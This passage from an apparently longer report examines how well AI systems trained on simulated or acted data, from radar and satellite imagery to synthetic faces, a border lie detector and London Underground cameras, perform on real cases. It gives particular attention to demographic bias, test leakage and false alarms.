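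Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, tested how the simulated ground under a vehicle affects accuracy. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the soil, so the soil changes how the vehicle looks on radar. Accuracy on MSTAR was 78 per cent when the simulation left out these bounces, 79 per cent with perfectly flat ground, and 82 to 86 per cent depending on which of nine kinds of rough ground was simulated. A network trained on all nine kinds matched the best network trained on one, so the right soil did not have to be known in advance. Averaging five such networks gave 87 per cent.

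As far as the researchers know, all the MSTAR vehicles stood on the same field, so the real images can't be used to test whether training on varied ground helps when the ground really varies. The researchers tested this on simulated images instead, and networks trained with one kind of ground lost nearly 4 points on average when the ground changed. This estimate is plausible, but it comes from the same simulator that produced the training data.

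Scalian develops both simulators, and the French defence ministry funded the two later papers. The team also used the same MSTAR test images in all three papers, and may have come to favour methods that suit them. In the 2025 paper, Camus and colleagues partly address this concern by mentioning a second test with other vehicles and another radar, in which the system's developers never saw the test data. They say the results were similar but give no figures.

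### Aircraft in satellite images

Overhead optical images show how much accuracy a system loses by training on simulated images when it has to find objects as well as name them. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) presents two sets of airport images. The real set has 253 satellite scenes from 112 places, in which people labelled about 14,700 aircraft. The synthetic set has 50,000 images of 15 simulated places, rendered with a game engine and containing about 630,000 aircraft. Two of the six researchers worked for AI.Reverie, the company whose simulator produced the synthetic images.

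The same detector was trained in three ways, and each version was tested on real images. One task was to find any aircraft. The other was to find civil aircraft and sort them into small, medium and large by wingspan. The table gives two forms of mean average precision. The strict form also penalises boxes that fit the aircraft loosely, while the lenient form accepts any box that overlaps the correct one by at least half.

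| Training images | Any aircraft, strict | Any aircraft, lenient | Size class, strict | Size class, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Synthetic | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, then about 10% of the real set | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The loss from synthetic training in finding aircraft is 0.18 on the strict measure but only 0.10 on the lenient one, so much of it came from badly drawn boxes around aircraft that the detector did find. When the detector also has to identify the size class, the loss is about a third on both measures. The detector trained on renderings could still find most aircraft, but it was much worse at telling the size classes apart. The loss was largest for small aircraft, where the score fell from 0.67 to 0.28 on the strict measure.

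The rendered set had about 43 times as many labelled aircraft, but that did not make up for the difference between rendered and real images. The real set had one advantage, though, because its training images came from the same satellite and sampling of airports as the test images. A small share of real images recovered most of the loss, but the researchers didn't train a detector on that share alone, so it is unclear how much the renderings contributed.

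The dataset labels military fighters, bombers, trainers and transports as well as civil aircraft, but the experiments cover only the detection of aircraft in general and of the three civil classes. They do not measure how often a detector trained on renderings misclassifies an airliner as a military transport, which would be the more important error for a targeting system.

### Weapons in X-rayed baggage

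To check that human screeners are paying attention, airports use software that takes an X-ray of a gun or knife scanned on its own and superimposes it on a real X-ray of a harmless bag. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Bhowmik, Wang and Gaus (2019) used this technique, called threat image projection, to produce training images for a detector.

They started with 7,603 real X-ray images of bags containing a firearm, parts of a firearm or a knife. They then made the same number of composited images from 3,366 harmless bags and 123 separate threat objects. Their software rotated each object by a random angle, placed it at a random spot inside the bag and adjusted its brightness to match the surroundings. They used 60 per cent of each set for training, and made a third training set of the same size that was half real and half composited. These are the results for their best detector.

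| Training images | Firearms | Firearm parts | Knives | Mean, real test bags | Mean, composited test bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Composited | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Half of each | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Training on composited images lowered accuracy by 0.10 on average, and the other three detectors tested lost about the same. The loss varied widely between objects and was only 0.05 for firearms but 0.19 for knives.

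The loss disappears on composited test bags, so a developer with no real images to test on would have concluded that composited training data was as good as real data. The composited bags were also easier, since even the detector trained on real images scored higher on them than on real bags. That detector had never seen the edge of a pasted object, yet it matched the detector trained on composited images when both were tested on composited bags. Detecting such edges therefore seems to have helped little here, although it could still be a shortcut in other datasets.

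Bhowmik and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the composited set's lack of variety. It had fewer different weapons than the real set, and they were not the weapons in the real test images. The real training and test images came from a random split of one collection recorded under the same conditions. As with the T-72, some of the accuracy that seems to be lost because the training images are artificial is lost because the test images show unfamiliar examples of a familiar class. X-raying a wider range of knives might fix that, but more careful compositing wouldn't.

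### From objects to people

The aircraft and tank results suggest that models trained on simulated data lose less accuracy at finding real objects than at telling similar ones apart. If the same is true of people, a detector trained on rendered figures would find most of the people in a real street but make far more mistakes when sorting them into narrower classes. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments included people. The sizes of the losses are an even weaker guide to performance on people, because radar is sensitive to details of a few centimetres that a camera would hardly register, and people change their clothes, posture and loads far more than a tank changes its equipment.

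Vehicle labels also differ from labels such as "guard" and "attacker". Whether a vehicle is a T-72 depends on how it is built, so a correct 3D model comes with a correct label. The 88 per cent accuracy on MSTAR shows that a single rule can sort both simulated and real vehicles fairly well, which means that the error of the best joint classifier in Ben-David and colleagues' formula is small. Even perfect accuracy on tanks would not make it more likely that one rule could separate guards from attackers in both a simulation and a real town, because these experiments measure covariate shift and contain no concept shift.

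These tests also don't measure the false positive rate for harmless scenes, which make up nearly everything a sensor records at a checkpoint or in a street. Every MSTAR image shows one of the ten vehicles, every satellite image in the aircraft tests contains at least one aircraft, and every one of the 7,603 real baggage images contains a prohibited item. The radar classifiers would have to label a civilian delivery van as one of the ten vehicles.

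## How well do computer-made faces and bodies stand in for real people?

The vehicle tests are only indirect evidence of how well a system recognises people. For more direct evidence, researchers have trained face recognition systems on computer-made people and tested them on photographs of real ones.

Unlike the classifiers described so far, face recognition has no fixed list of classes. A network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and the system calculates how similar two templates are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the system treats both photographs as showing the same person. Training moves templates of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart, so developers need several pictures of each of many thousands of people. If the training data includes few people from some group, training does little to separate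 their templates. These may end up close together, and the system can then mistake two people from that group for the same person.

Researchers use synthetic faces mainly because of problems with how real images are collected, rather than because real images are scarce. *SDFR* (2024), the summary of a competition in training with synthetic faces, points out that the large real collections were crawled from the internet without people's consent, which raises legal and ethical problems.

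### Accuracy after training on synthetic faces

*DigiFace-1M* (2022) introduced a public dataset of 1.22 million rendered images of 110,000 invented people. It also evaluated a network trained on these images against five standard benchmarks of real photographs, in which the system must decide whether two pictures show the same person. Half of the pairs do, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. The table compares the results with those of SynFace, an earlier system trained on faces made by an older type of generative model.

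| Training images | Labeled Faces in the Wild (one of the five) | Average of all five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated faces (SynFace) | 91.93% | 74.75% |
| Rendered faces | 96.17% | 86.37% |
| Rendered faces, then 120,000 real images | 99.33% | 93.61% |

On average, the network trained on rendered faces had an error rate of about 14 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for SynFace, a reduction of 46 per cent. Adding 120,000 real images, which amount to only 2 per cent of a commonly used real dataset, lowered the rate to about 6 per cent. The makers call this result comparable to that of methods trained on millions of real photographs. A small share of real images had a similar effect on the aircraft detector.

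By late 2025, the review *Beyond Real Faces* had recommended several synthetic datasets for training. It also lists creating synthetic faces without real data at any stage as future research, which suggests that existing methods still rely on real faces at some point.

Sorting pairs is much easier than a police search, which compares one photograph with every photograph in a database. If the database held 180,000 photographs and one comparison in a thousand produced a false match, each search would return about 180 wrong photographs. Testers therefore set thresholds so that only a few in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match. A network trained on renderings could sort pairs almost as well as one trained on real faces and still do much worse at those thresholds. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on women, older people or people with dark skin.

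### What a face generator inherits

Synthetic faces could in principle correct the demographic imbalance in real face datasets, because a developer can ask the generator for equal numbers of each demographic group. According to *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025), the real dataset CASIA-WebFace is 84.5 per cent Caucasian, 11.3 per cent African, 2.6 per cent Asian and 1.6 per cent Indian, and 41.1 per cent female.

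Equal numbers don't guarantee equal variety, though. Suppose a generator is trained on photographs of 10,000 people in those proportions, including 8,450 Caucasian people and 160 Indian people. The developer then uses it to create 2,500 new faces for each of the four groups. The groups are now the same size, but what the generator learned about the distinguishing features of Indian faces still comes from 160 people. A recognition network trained on the new dataset gets many examples of Indian faces, but it may get none of the kinds that were missing from the original photographs.

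*Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (2023) examined existing datasets and models and found that the generators produced faces about as diverse as the photographs they were trained on. However, the face recognition models trained on synthetic faces were more biased than a comparison model trained on real ones, in an analysis that covered sex, age, ethnicity and pose. Switching to synthetic faces therefore doesn't remove bias by itself.

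Synthetic faces look more promising when they are used to correct networks already trained on real ones. The 2025 comparison cites work by Melzi and colleagues, who used a synthetic dataset called GANDiffFace to reduce gender and demographic bias in networks trained on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because the synthetic faces did not replace the real ones. A developer who balances a dataset this way still has to measure error rates on real photographs of each group, since they can't be inferred from the proportions in the training set.

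Rendering avoids some of this inheritance, but a renderer can only combine the head shapes, skin textures and hairstyles that its makers put into it. It has a clear advantage over a generative model because the same 3D head always represents the same person. With generated images, nobody knows for certain whether two similar faces should count as one person or two.

For *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), researchers generated 10,200 synthetic faces, arranged them in 48,000 pairs and collected 555,000 human judgements about the faces' attributes and whether each pair showed the same person. They used the pairs to test three public recognition models rather than to train new ones. Synthetic faces suit this kind of test because a researcher can change one attribute, such as skin tone, while keeping the others roughly constant, and see whether the error rate changes.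 However, the correct answers are human judgements, so the test can't be more reliable than those judgements. *Beyond Real Faces* describes synthetic faces as promising for uncovering hidden biases, but test datasets as the weaker branch of the field.

### People seen from a drone

A drone's camera shows people from above, often only a few pixels in size, and their appearance changes with the drone's height and angle. *Archangel* (Shen, Lee and Kwon, 2022) describes a dataset from work at the US Army Research Laboratory that contains real and synthetic images of people under similar imaging conditions. The dataset also records the drone's position and each person's pose. Developers can use this information to check whether a detector misses people at a particular height or angle, and whether it fails at the same heights and angles on real and synthetic images. An overall score on an ordinary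 test set would hide such patterns.

*Archangel* is designed like the matched radar images in SAMPLE and has a similar weakness. A military developer would rarely know the conditions of the next mission well enough to reproduce them. The benchmark also tests whether a system can find people, not whether it can tell a guard from an attacker.

The best comparison for that kind of distinction is the experiment by Waite and colleagues, in which detectors that learned about shooters only from synthetic images scored at most half as well as those that learned only from real ones. This is a much larger loss than the face benchmarks suggest, although the measures differ and the experiment was small. Part of the reason may be that a renderer can label identity correctly, whereas a designer has to invent what a shooter looks like.

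### False matches in UK police searches

Systems that police already use provide a baseline for how unevenly errors fall on real groups. UK forces can search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for faces that resemble a suspect's. Officers then review the candidates. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the government published in December 2025, reports a test of the search software, version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID by the German company Cognitec.

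The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The volunteer had a photograph in the database in 3,513 searches and did not in the other 3,914.

When the person was in the database and the software returned its best candidates regardless of score, it ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The groups differ in the searches for people who are not in the database, where every candidate is wrong. The false positive rate here is the share of those searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. The first row of the table shows the share of people in the database whom the search finds.

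| Threshold | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the database found | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Women | 0% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 18.7% | 41.7% |
| Men | 0% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 7.3% | 23.2% |
| White | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
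| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

The laboratory tested the differences for statistical significance at a match threshold of 0.8. At this threshold, the false match rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for White people, but the ratio is unstable because the White rate probably reflects a single false match. At 0.7, where false matches are common in every group, the ratio is about 4. The difference between Black women and Black men at 0.8 is also significant, though it is based on only 60 women and 51 men. The rate also differs by age, at 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

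A threshold of 0.9 eliminated false positives in the test, but the search missed more people who were in the database. It found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of White people and 87 per cent of Black people. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully argued for keeping the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

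The results of an earlier laboratory test of NEC's NeoFace also depended on the threshold. Computer Weekly reports no significant demographic differences at a threshold of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports an imbalance affecting Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. These thresholds can't be compared with Cognitec's because each algorithm has its own scale.

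A false match in a police search puts at risk the person already in the database, who may become a suspect. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search photograph, so who is falsely matched depends on whom police search for as well as on the algorithm. The laboratory estimated each group's share of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7 if the search photographs followed arrest numbers for the six groups. Black women, who make up 1 per cent of those arrests, would be 9 per cent of the false top candidates. Asian men make up 7 per cent of the arrests and would be 27 per cent of the false top candidates, while White men make up 69 per cent of the arrests and would be 29 per cent.

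The volunteers' photographs were sharp and mostly frontal, so the test may not represent searches with grainy security footage. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows that very small images can produce high similarity scores between different people, and that false matches also increase when a face is turned away from the camera. Grother recommends never giving the network these out-of-distribution inputs.

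The laboratory's report does not describe Cognitec's training data or mention whether any of it was synthetic, so the test can't show whether synthetic faces caused or reduced the differences. The tested software also dates from 2020, and Cognitec had reached version 5.9 when the results came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report reposted by the AI Incident Database. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that nobody had told it about the bias before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

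### Differences by region of birth

NIST tests algorithms from many developers on government photographs, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, which suffers, for instance, when a camera underexposes dark skin. False match rates differ between groups even with excellent photographs, because an algorithm may give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group than from another. NIST names under-representation in the training data as one possible cause.

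NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (last updated December 2025) gives examples of large differences between groups in searches of a database of about 350,000 people. The false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women in one example, and the rate for West African women was about 19 times as high.

These ratios partly reflect who is in the database, as NIST warns. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances for a false match. If false matches stay within a group and increase in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size gives ratios of about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the algorithm's difficulty with these two groups differs much less than the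 ratios of 200 and 19 imply. It also shows that the makeup of the database explains only a small part of the gap with Eastern European women.

Comparing photographs one pair at a time avoids the problem. Grother shows results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, with the threshold set so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people are wrongly accepted as matches overall. When both men came from the same region, the false match rates he highlights range from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550. Comparing a man with 10,000 strangers from his own region would therefore produce an average of about 0.4 false matches at the lower rate and more than 6 at the higher one.

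NIST tests these algorithms as black boxes to protect the developers' trade secrets, so its results don't show whether an algorithm was trained on real or synthetic faces, or how many people from each group were in the training data. A developer could test the claim that synthetic faces reduce bias by submitting two versions of an algorithm to NIST that differ only in the synthetic faces used to train them.

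### Estimating the age of asylum seekers

Facial age estimation estimates a person's age from a photograph without identifying them. The UK wants to use it when an asylum seeker without documents claims to be a child and officials doubt the claim. According to the Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (May 2026), the technology was not yet in use. The Home Office planned to test it throughout 2026 and introduce it at the border in 2027, with immigration officers still making the decision.

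The guide says that even the best systems have an error of around 2.5 years at ages 16 to 18, where the decision matters most. It describes the training data only as very large sets of photographs of people of known age, without naming a dataset or mentioning synthetic faces. It says that vendors train their products to represent the broadest possible range of users, but outsiders can't check how closely the training faces resemble those of asylum seekers.

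Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on seven age-estimation algorithms. The Home Office had tested them on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits, with a smaller subset showing asylum seekers. Only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when doubts about age usually arise. Those photographs were of "routinely worse" quality than later pictures of the same people. The Home Office also suspected that stress and hardship make some asylum seekers look older, but it could not separate this effect from that of poor image quality.

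The best-performing supplier's system overestimated the age of minors and, on average, estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. For girls from Sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was 4.6 years. People from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group in UK age disputes in 2025, so the errors were highest among the people officials would use the system on most.

The Home Office has since chosen Cognitec as its supplier, but it is unclear whether those results came from Cognitec's system. Lighthouse Reports therefore analysed NIST's separate test of a Cognitec algorithm submitted in April 2026. With a cut-off at 18, the algorithm classified more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in good photographs from immigration offices, and more than two thirds in hurried webcam photographs from the border. Across all the datasets, it classified more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults,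 but fewer than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. Cognitec replied that its algorithm's bias is low compared with that of other algorithms of similar accuracy, and that it is diversifying its training and testing data. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and demographic differences are falling among the newest algorithms.

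Officials could reduce the number of children classified as adults by raising the cut-off, known as the challenge age, but more adults would then pass as children. The relative difference in error rates between groups would also grow. At a challenge age of 24, West African 16-year-olds were more than ten times as likely as Eastern European 16-year-olds to be misclassified as adults by the algorithm, compared with about twice as likely at 18.

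Officers make many mistakes without the technology. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites official figures showing that 17 per cent of the people whom officers first judged to be adults in the second half of 2025 later turned out to be children. This figure can't be compared directly with Cognitec's error rates because it depends on how many of the applicants were children. A fair comparison would need officers and software to judge the same photographs, taken at the first encounter, of people whose ages later became known.

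## What happens when a system learns lying or violence from actors?

Identity and age are usually on record, but nobody has a record of every lie that got past a border guard, or of which raised hands were about to strike someone. Developers who want labelled examples of lying or violence therefore ask people to act them out. A lie detector for the EU's borders and a camera system in a London Underground station both learned from such staged data.

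### A lie detector for travellers

The iBorderCtrl research project received 4.5 million euros from the EU to speed up checks on non-EU travellers, with pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. It included a lie detector that travellers would use on their own computers before the trip. An avatar in a guard's uniform would ask questions, and software would look for signs of lying in the webcam video.

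Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University adapted the detector from Silent Talker, an earlier system with a reported accuracy of 74 to 87 per cent in experiments. Its designers don't think that any single sign, such as looking away, reveals a lie. Instead, they train a neural network to find combinations of many small movements. O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, describe the steps:

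1. Small networks find the head and eyes in each frame of the video.
2. Other networks record their state, for instance whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed.
3. The software summarises one second of video (30 frames) as 38 numbers, which describe the eyes, the face and its angle to the camera, among other things.
4. Another network turns these numbers into a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive).
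5. The software averages the scores over a whole answer. It labels the answer truthful at −0.05 or below, deceptive at +0.05 or above, and unknown in between.

To train the network in step 4, the researchers needed videos of people lying and people telling the truth. They asked 32 volunteers to pack a suitcase with clothes, toiletries and a boxed bottle of perfume. Fifteen of them kept their own identities and answered truthfully. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative, and an accomplice of the researchers put something forbidden in the perfume box. This was a test tube that supposedly held an infectious agent, a packet of soap powder that stood in for drugs, or some seeds.

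Each volunteer then sat in front of a webcam while a still picture of a guard asked 13 questions in a synthetic voice. These included "What is your family name?" and "What is in your case?" A researcher controlled the picture remotely and moved on to the next question after each answer.

### Why accuracy fell from 97 to 75 per cent

O'Shea and colleagues tested the network in two ways, with very different results.

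| People in the test | Accuracy, truthful | Accuracy, deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Also in the training data | 96.55% | 96.78% |
| Not in the training data | 75.55% | 73.66% |

For the test in the top row, the researchers split the one-second slices of video into training, validation and test sets. Each slice was in only one set, but slices of the same person were in all three. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, because information about the test examples reaches the network during training.

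The leak between the training and test data was probably worse than it sounds. The researchers obtained 86,586 slices from 448 video files, or about 193 per file. If the slices didn't overlap, the average answer would have lasted more than three minutes, which is long for a question as simple as the speaker's first name. The researchers used a sliding window, so neighbouring slices probably share most of their frames. If the window moved one frame at a time, 193 slices would fit into about seven seconds, and many test slices would have had a near-copy in the training set.

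Each volunteer also played only one role. A network that recognised people by how they blink or hold their head could therefore have identified who was playing a liar without learning anything about lying. This would be a shortcut like the one in the X-ray network that identified hospitals. O'Shea and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the network had learned some psychological properties of the people it then classified.

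For the test in the bottom row, they removed one truthful and one deceptive volunteer at random, trained the network on the other 30, and tested it on the two they had removed. They did this nine times. The table shows the accuracy for each person.

| Test pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful person | 100% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 100% | 72% | 100% | 38% | 80% |
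| Deceptive person | 57% | 36% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Accuracy varied widely from person to person. The network was right every time about five of the liars, but only 10 per cent of the time about another. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for average accuracy, calculated from the individual scores, runs from 57 to 94 per cent for truthful people and from 47 to 100 per cent for liars, so the result for liars is compatible with guessing. The researchers set out to show that detection was statistically better than chance, but they report no significance test.

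Even this test may not have been entirely clean, because they adjusted the cut-off scores by hand using data from the same experiment.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), of Cardiff University, give the most detailed critique of the project in *The politics of deceptive borders*. They point out that slices from one person resemble each other, so 86,586 slices from 32 people contain much less information than the same number of independent samples would. With 30 people in training and 38 numbers per slice, a network can easily find patterns that fit those people and nobody else.

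They also note that one of the 38 numbers encodes the person's gender. Twelve of the 15 truthful volunteers were men, compared with 10 of the 17 liars. A rule that labelled every woman a liar and every man truthful would classify 19 of the 32 correctly, or 59 per cent. So would a rule that labelled white Europeans liars and the volunteers listed as Asian or Arabic truthful. Nobody has shown that the network used such rules, but O'Shea and colleagues accept that the imbalance might have influenced it.

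### What an assigned lie leaves out

A larger and more balanced group of volunteers would still be acting. They lie because a researcher asked them to, and nothing happens to them if the lie fails. A real smuggler has chosen to lie, may have practised, and could go to prison. An honest traveller may also be frightened, for instance of being turned away over a missing document. If the network learned to treat signs of stress as signs of lying, it would misjudge that traveller. This is concept shift, because the same face should get a different label at a real border.

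The volunteers who played liars also had to remember a stranger's biography, so the network may have learned what people look like when they try to recall an unfamiliar birthplace. A smuggler who travels under his own name could truthfully answer questions about his name, birthday and citizenship, and would need to lie only about what was in his suitcase.

According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the volunteers who played liars gave some true answers as well as false ones. O'Shea and colleagues don't explain whether they labelled the true answers as truthful or deceptive.

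The researchers tried to vary how much seemed to be at stake. Some volunteers with the test tube watched a video about turning its contents into a weapon. This was meant to be the most intense condition, and the seeds the mildest. But the 17 liars were split into four groups of about four people each, and the researchers didn't publish separate results for each group. The experiment therefore can't show whether the network did better or worse as the lie became more serious.

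Other researchers have tried to make lies more realistic. The developers of AVATAR, a lie detector tested at the US border with Mexico, offered volunteers substantial bonuses if professional interviewers judged them credible. Another team used recordings of real trials and labelled the speakers as truthful or deceptive using verdicts and police-verified testimony. Those lies had real consequences, but courts can be wrong, and a witness in court may not behave like a traveller at a webcam.

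Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik doubt that the face reveals lies at all. They cite reviews that found people do little better than chance when they judge lies from non-verbal behaviour. One explanation is that honest people also work hard to appear honest when the outcome matters. They also object that iBorderCtrl used 30 frames per second, while researchers usually film micro-expressions, which last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, at about 200.

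O'Shea and colleagues distinguish their "microgestures", such as an eye half closing, from micro-expressions of emotion. They argue that their method needs no psychological theory of why a movement occurs. This answers part of the objection, but it makes the training data even more important. Without a theory of why liars move differently, the only reason to expect the network to work on travellers is that it worked on the volunteers.

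The planned system's avatar could also have affected people's behaviour differently from the one in the experiment. The volunteers faced a still picture with a neutral expression, whereas the final avatar was supposed to move and to change its attitude from question to question according to how deceptive the traveller seemed. A traveller wrongly judged deceptive early on might have faced a less friendly interviewer and become more nervous.

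### How many flagged travellers would be lying

Half of the volunteers were liars, presumably a far higher share than at any border. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik apply the base-rate formula to the system's results for people it had not seen in training. If 50 of 1,000 travellers lie, the system flags 37 of them and 232 of the 950 honest travellers, so only 13.7 per cent of those flagged are lying. If one traveller in 1,000 lies, that share falls to 0.3 per cent. For half of the flags to be correct, about one traveller in four would have to be lying.

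They conclude that the tool is very unlikely to work in practice, even if the laboratory results hold at the border. The arithmetic alone doesn't quite establish this, because the tool's usefulness depends on what happens to the people it flags. If guards only asked those 269 travellers a few more questions, they would be questioning 37 liars, compared with about 13 if they chose 269 travellers at random.

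The uncertainty about the error rates is a more serious problem for the project. At the lower end of both confidence intervals, the system catches 47 per cent of liars and flags 43 per cent of honest people. Only 5.4 per cent of the people it flags would then be lying, about the same as if guards chose travellers at random.

The developers had anticipated some of the criticism. They described their system as a prototype with untuned networks and unprocessed data, said they had too little training data, and expected more participants to improve accuracy on unseen people. More volunteers would narrow the confidence intervals and correct the imbalance between the groups, but the system would still be trained on acted lies.

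The project also planned for a human guard to interview travellers flagged by the system. That would give an honest traveller a chance to clear up a mistake, provided the guard doesn't treat the score as evidence of guilt. The interviews would not catch the 13 liars the system misses.

### The pilot at the Hungarian border

The first journalist to try the system took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019, as described in The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the system judged four answers false and gave her a score of 48 out of 100. A Hungarian police officer told her that the result suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw the result only after filing a data access request, because the system doesn't usually show it to travellers.

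One person's result can't establish an error rate, but hers is close to what the laboratory test would predict. A system that wrongly labels 24.45 per cent of an honest person's answers as false would mislabel an average of 3.9 answers out of 16. This comparison assumes that the laboratory percentages refer to answers and that the pilot used a similar network.

Ray Bull, a professor of criminal investigation who has helped British police with interview techniques, told The Intercept that the project was "not credible" because there is no evidence that facial microgestures measure lying accurately. The project's spokesperson declined to answer questions. The project argued on its website that discrimination could not occur because the test was voluntary, but consent doesn't reduce errors or distribute them more evenly.

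The pilot was due to end in August 2019, and other EU countries might have adopted the system if it had succeeded. Researchers at the Hermes Center, an Italian digital rights group, had obtained hundreds of pages of internal documents by then, but many were completely blacked out.

A voluntary pilot could at best have measured false alarms, because people who plan to lie to a border guard are unlikely to volunteer for a lie detector. The project would also have needed to find out afterwards who had lied. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik write that little is known about the results of earlier border pilots. They do report that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spent three years and £2.4 million testing a different technology, software that analyses people's voices for signs of lying, and concluded that it was not useful.

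### Staged scenes at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL) used acted scenes for a much wider range of behaviour. From October 2022 to September 2023, it tested software that analysed live video from cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London. The software alerted station supervisors to events such as falls, people on the track, smoking and weapons. *Smart Stations*, TfL's review published after the trial, describes how the software worked.

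Before launching each alert, TfL's team acted out the behaviour at the station, sometimes for many days, both to train the models and to test whether alerts appeared. TfL writes that these simulations were "required for machine learning" and that more examples improved the models and reduced the risk of false alerts. It doesn't mention using different actors for training and testing, so the tests may have had the same leak as the suitcase experiment.

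Some of the training data was real footage. TfL planned to give its supplier sample footage from the station's cameras, with faces blurred. For fare evasion, the team also watched hours of recordings, noted cases the software had missed and used them for further training. This led to what TfL calls a "huge increase" in fare evasion alerts. The team can't use the same method to improve weapon detection unless someone brings a weapon into the station.

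Acted scenes seem to have worked reasonably well for falls, because a person on the floor looks much the same whether the fall is real or not. In one simulation, a member of staff walked down the stairs and fell to the floor. During the trial, the system detected several real passengers who had fallen and needed help. It also sent alerts about rough sleepers, beggars and people sitting on the platform with their legs over the edge. TfL treated these alerts as useful, but they show that the software had learned to recognise posture rather than injury.

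The actors also performed in the station where the system would run, in front of the same cameras. This avoids the shift between places that affects many other systems, but it ties the training to one station. TfL expects it would need further simulations to extend the system to others. By January 2025, TfL was testing similar technology at Custom House station on the Docklands Light Railway, according to *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms* (2025).

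### Raised arms, scooters and children

TfL wanted the software to detect aggression but lacked the training data. It had the software detect raised arms instead, which it describes as common behaviour linked to aggression. Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* (2024) objects that people also raise their arms when they are frustrated or want someone in a crowd to notice them. People can also kick, shove or threaten someone without raising their arms.

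The trigger produced 66 alerts, some of them from simulations. No workplace violence was reported at the station during the trial, so the trial couldn't show whether the system would have noticed a real attack.

TfL also gave the trigger a more suitable purpose. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach their radio could raise their arms to alert a supervisor. This avoids guessing what the gesture means, because staff have agreed on its meaning in advance.

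Bicycles and scooters caused 644 of the 720 alerts in the crime and antisocial behaviour category. TfL eventually switched these triggers off because they produced many false alerts. The software could not tell an unfolded bike from what TfL calls a "normal bike", or an e-scooter from a child's scooter.

Children also triggered unwanted alerts at the ticket gates, where the software looked for tailgating, in which two people pass through a gate together and only one pays. Alerts rose sharply when children were travelling to and from school, because the software flagged parents and children who went through together. It had correctly detected what TfL asked for, but TfL had not thought of this exception when it defined tailgating.

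The team fixed this by excluding people shorter than the gate. This simple rule was enough because small children look different from most fare evaders. No similar rule exists for raised arms, because whether they are a greeting or a threat depends on what the person intends.

### The firearms officer and the six weapon alerts

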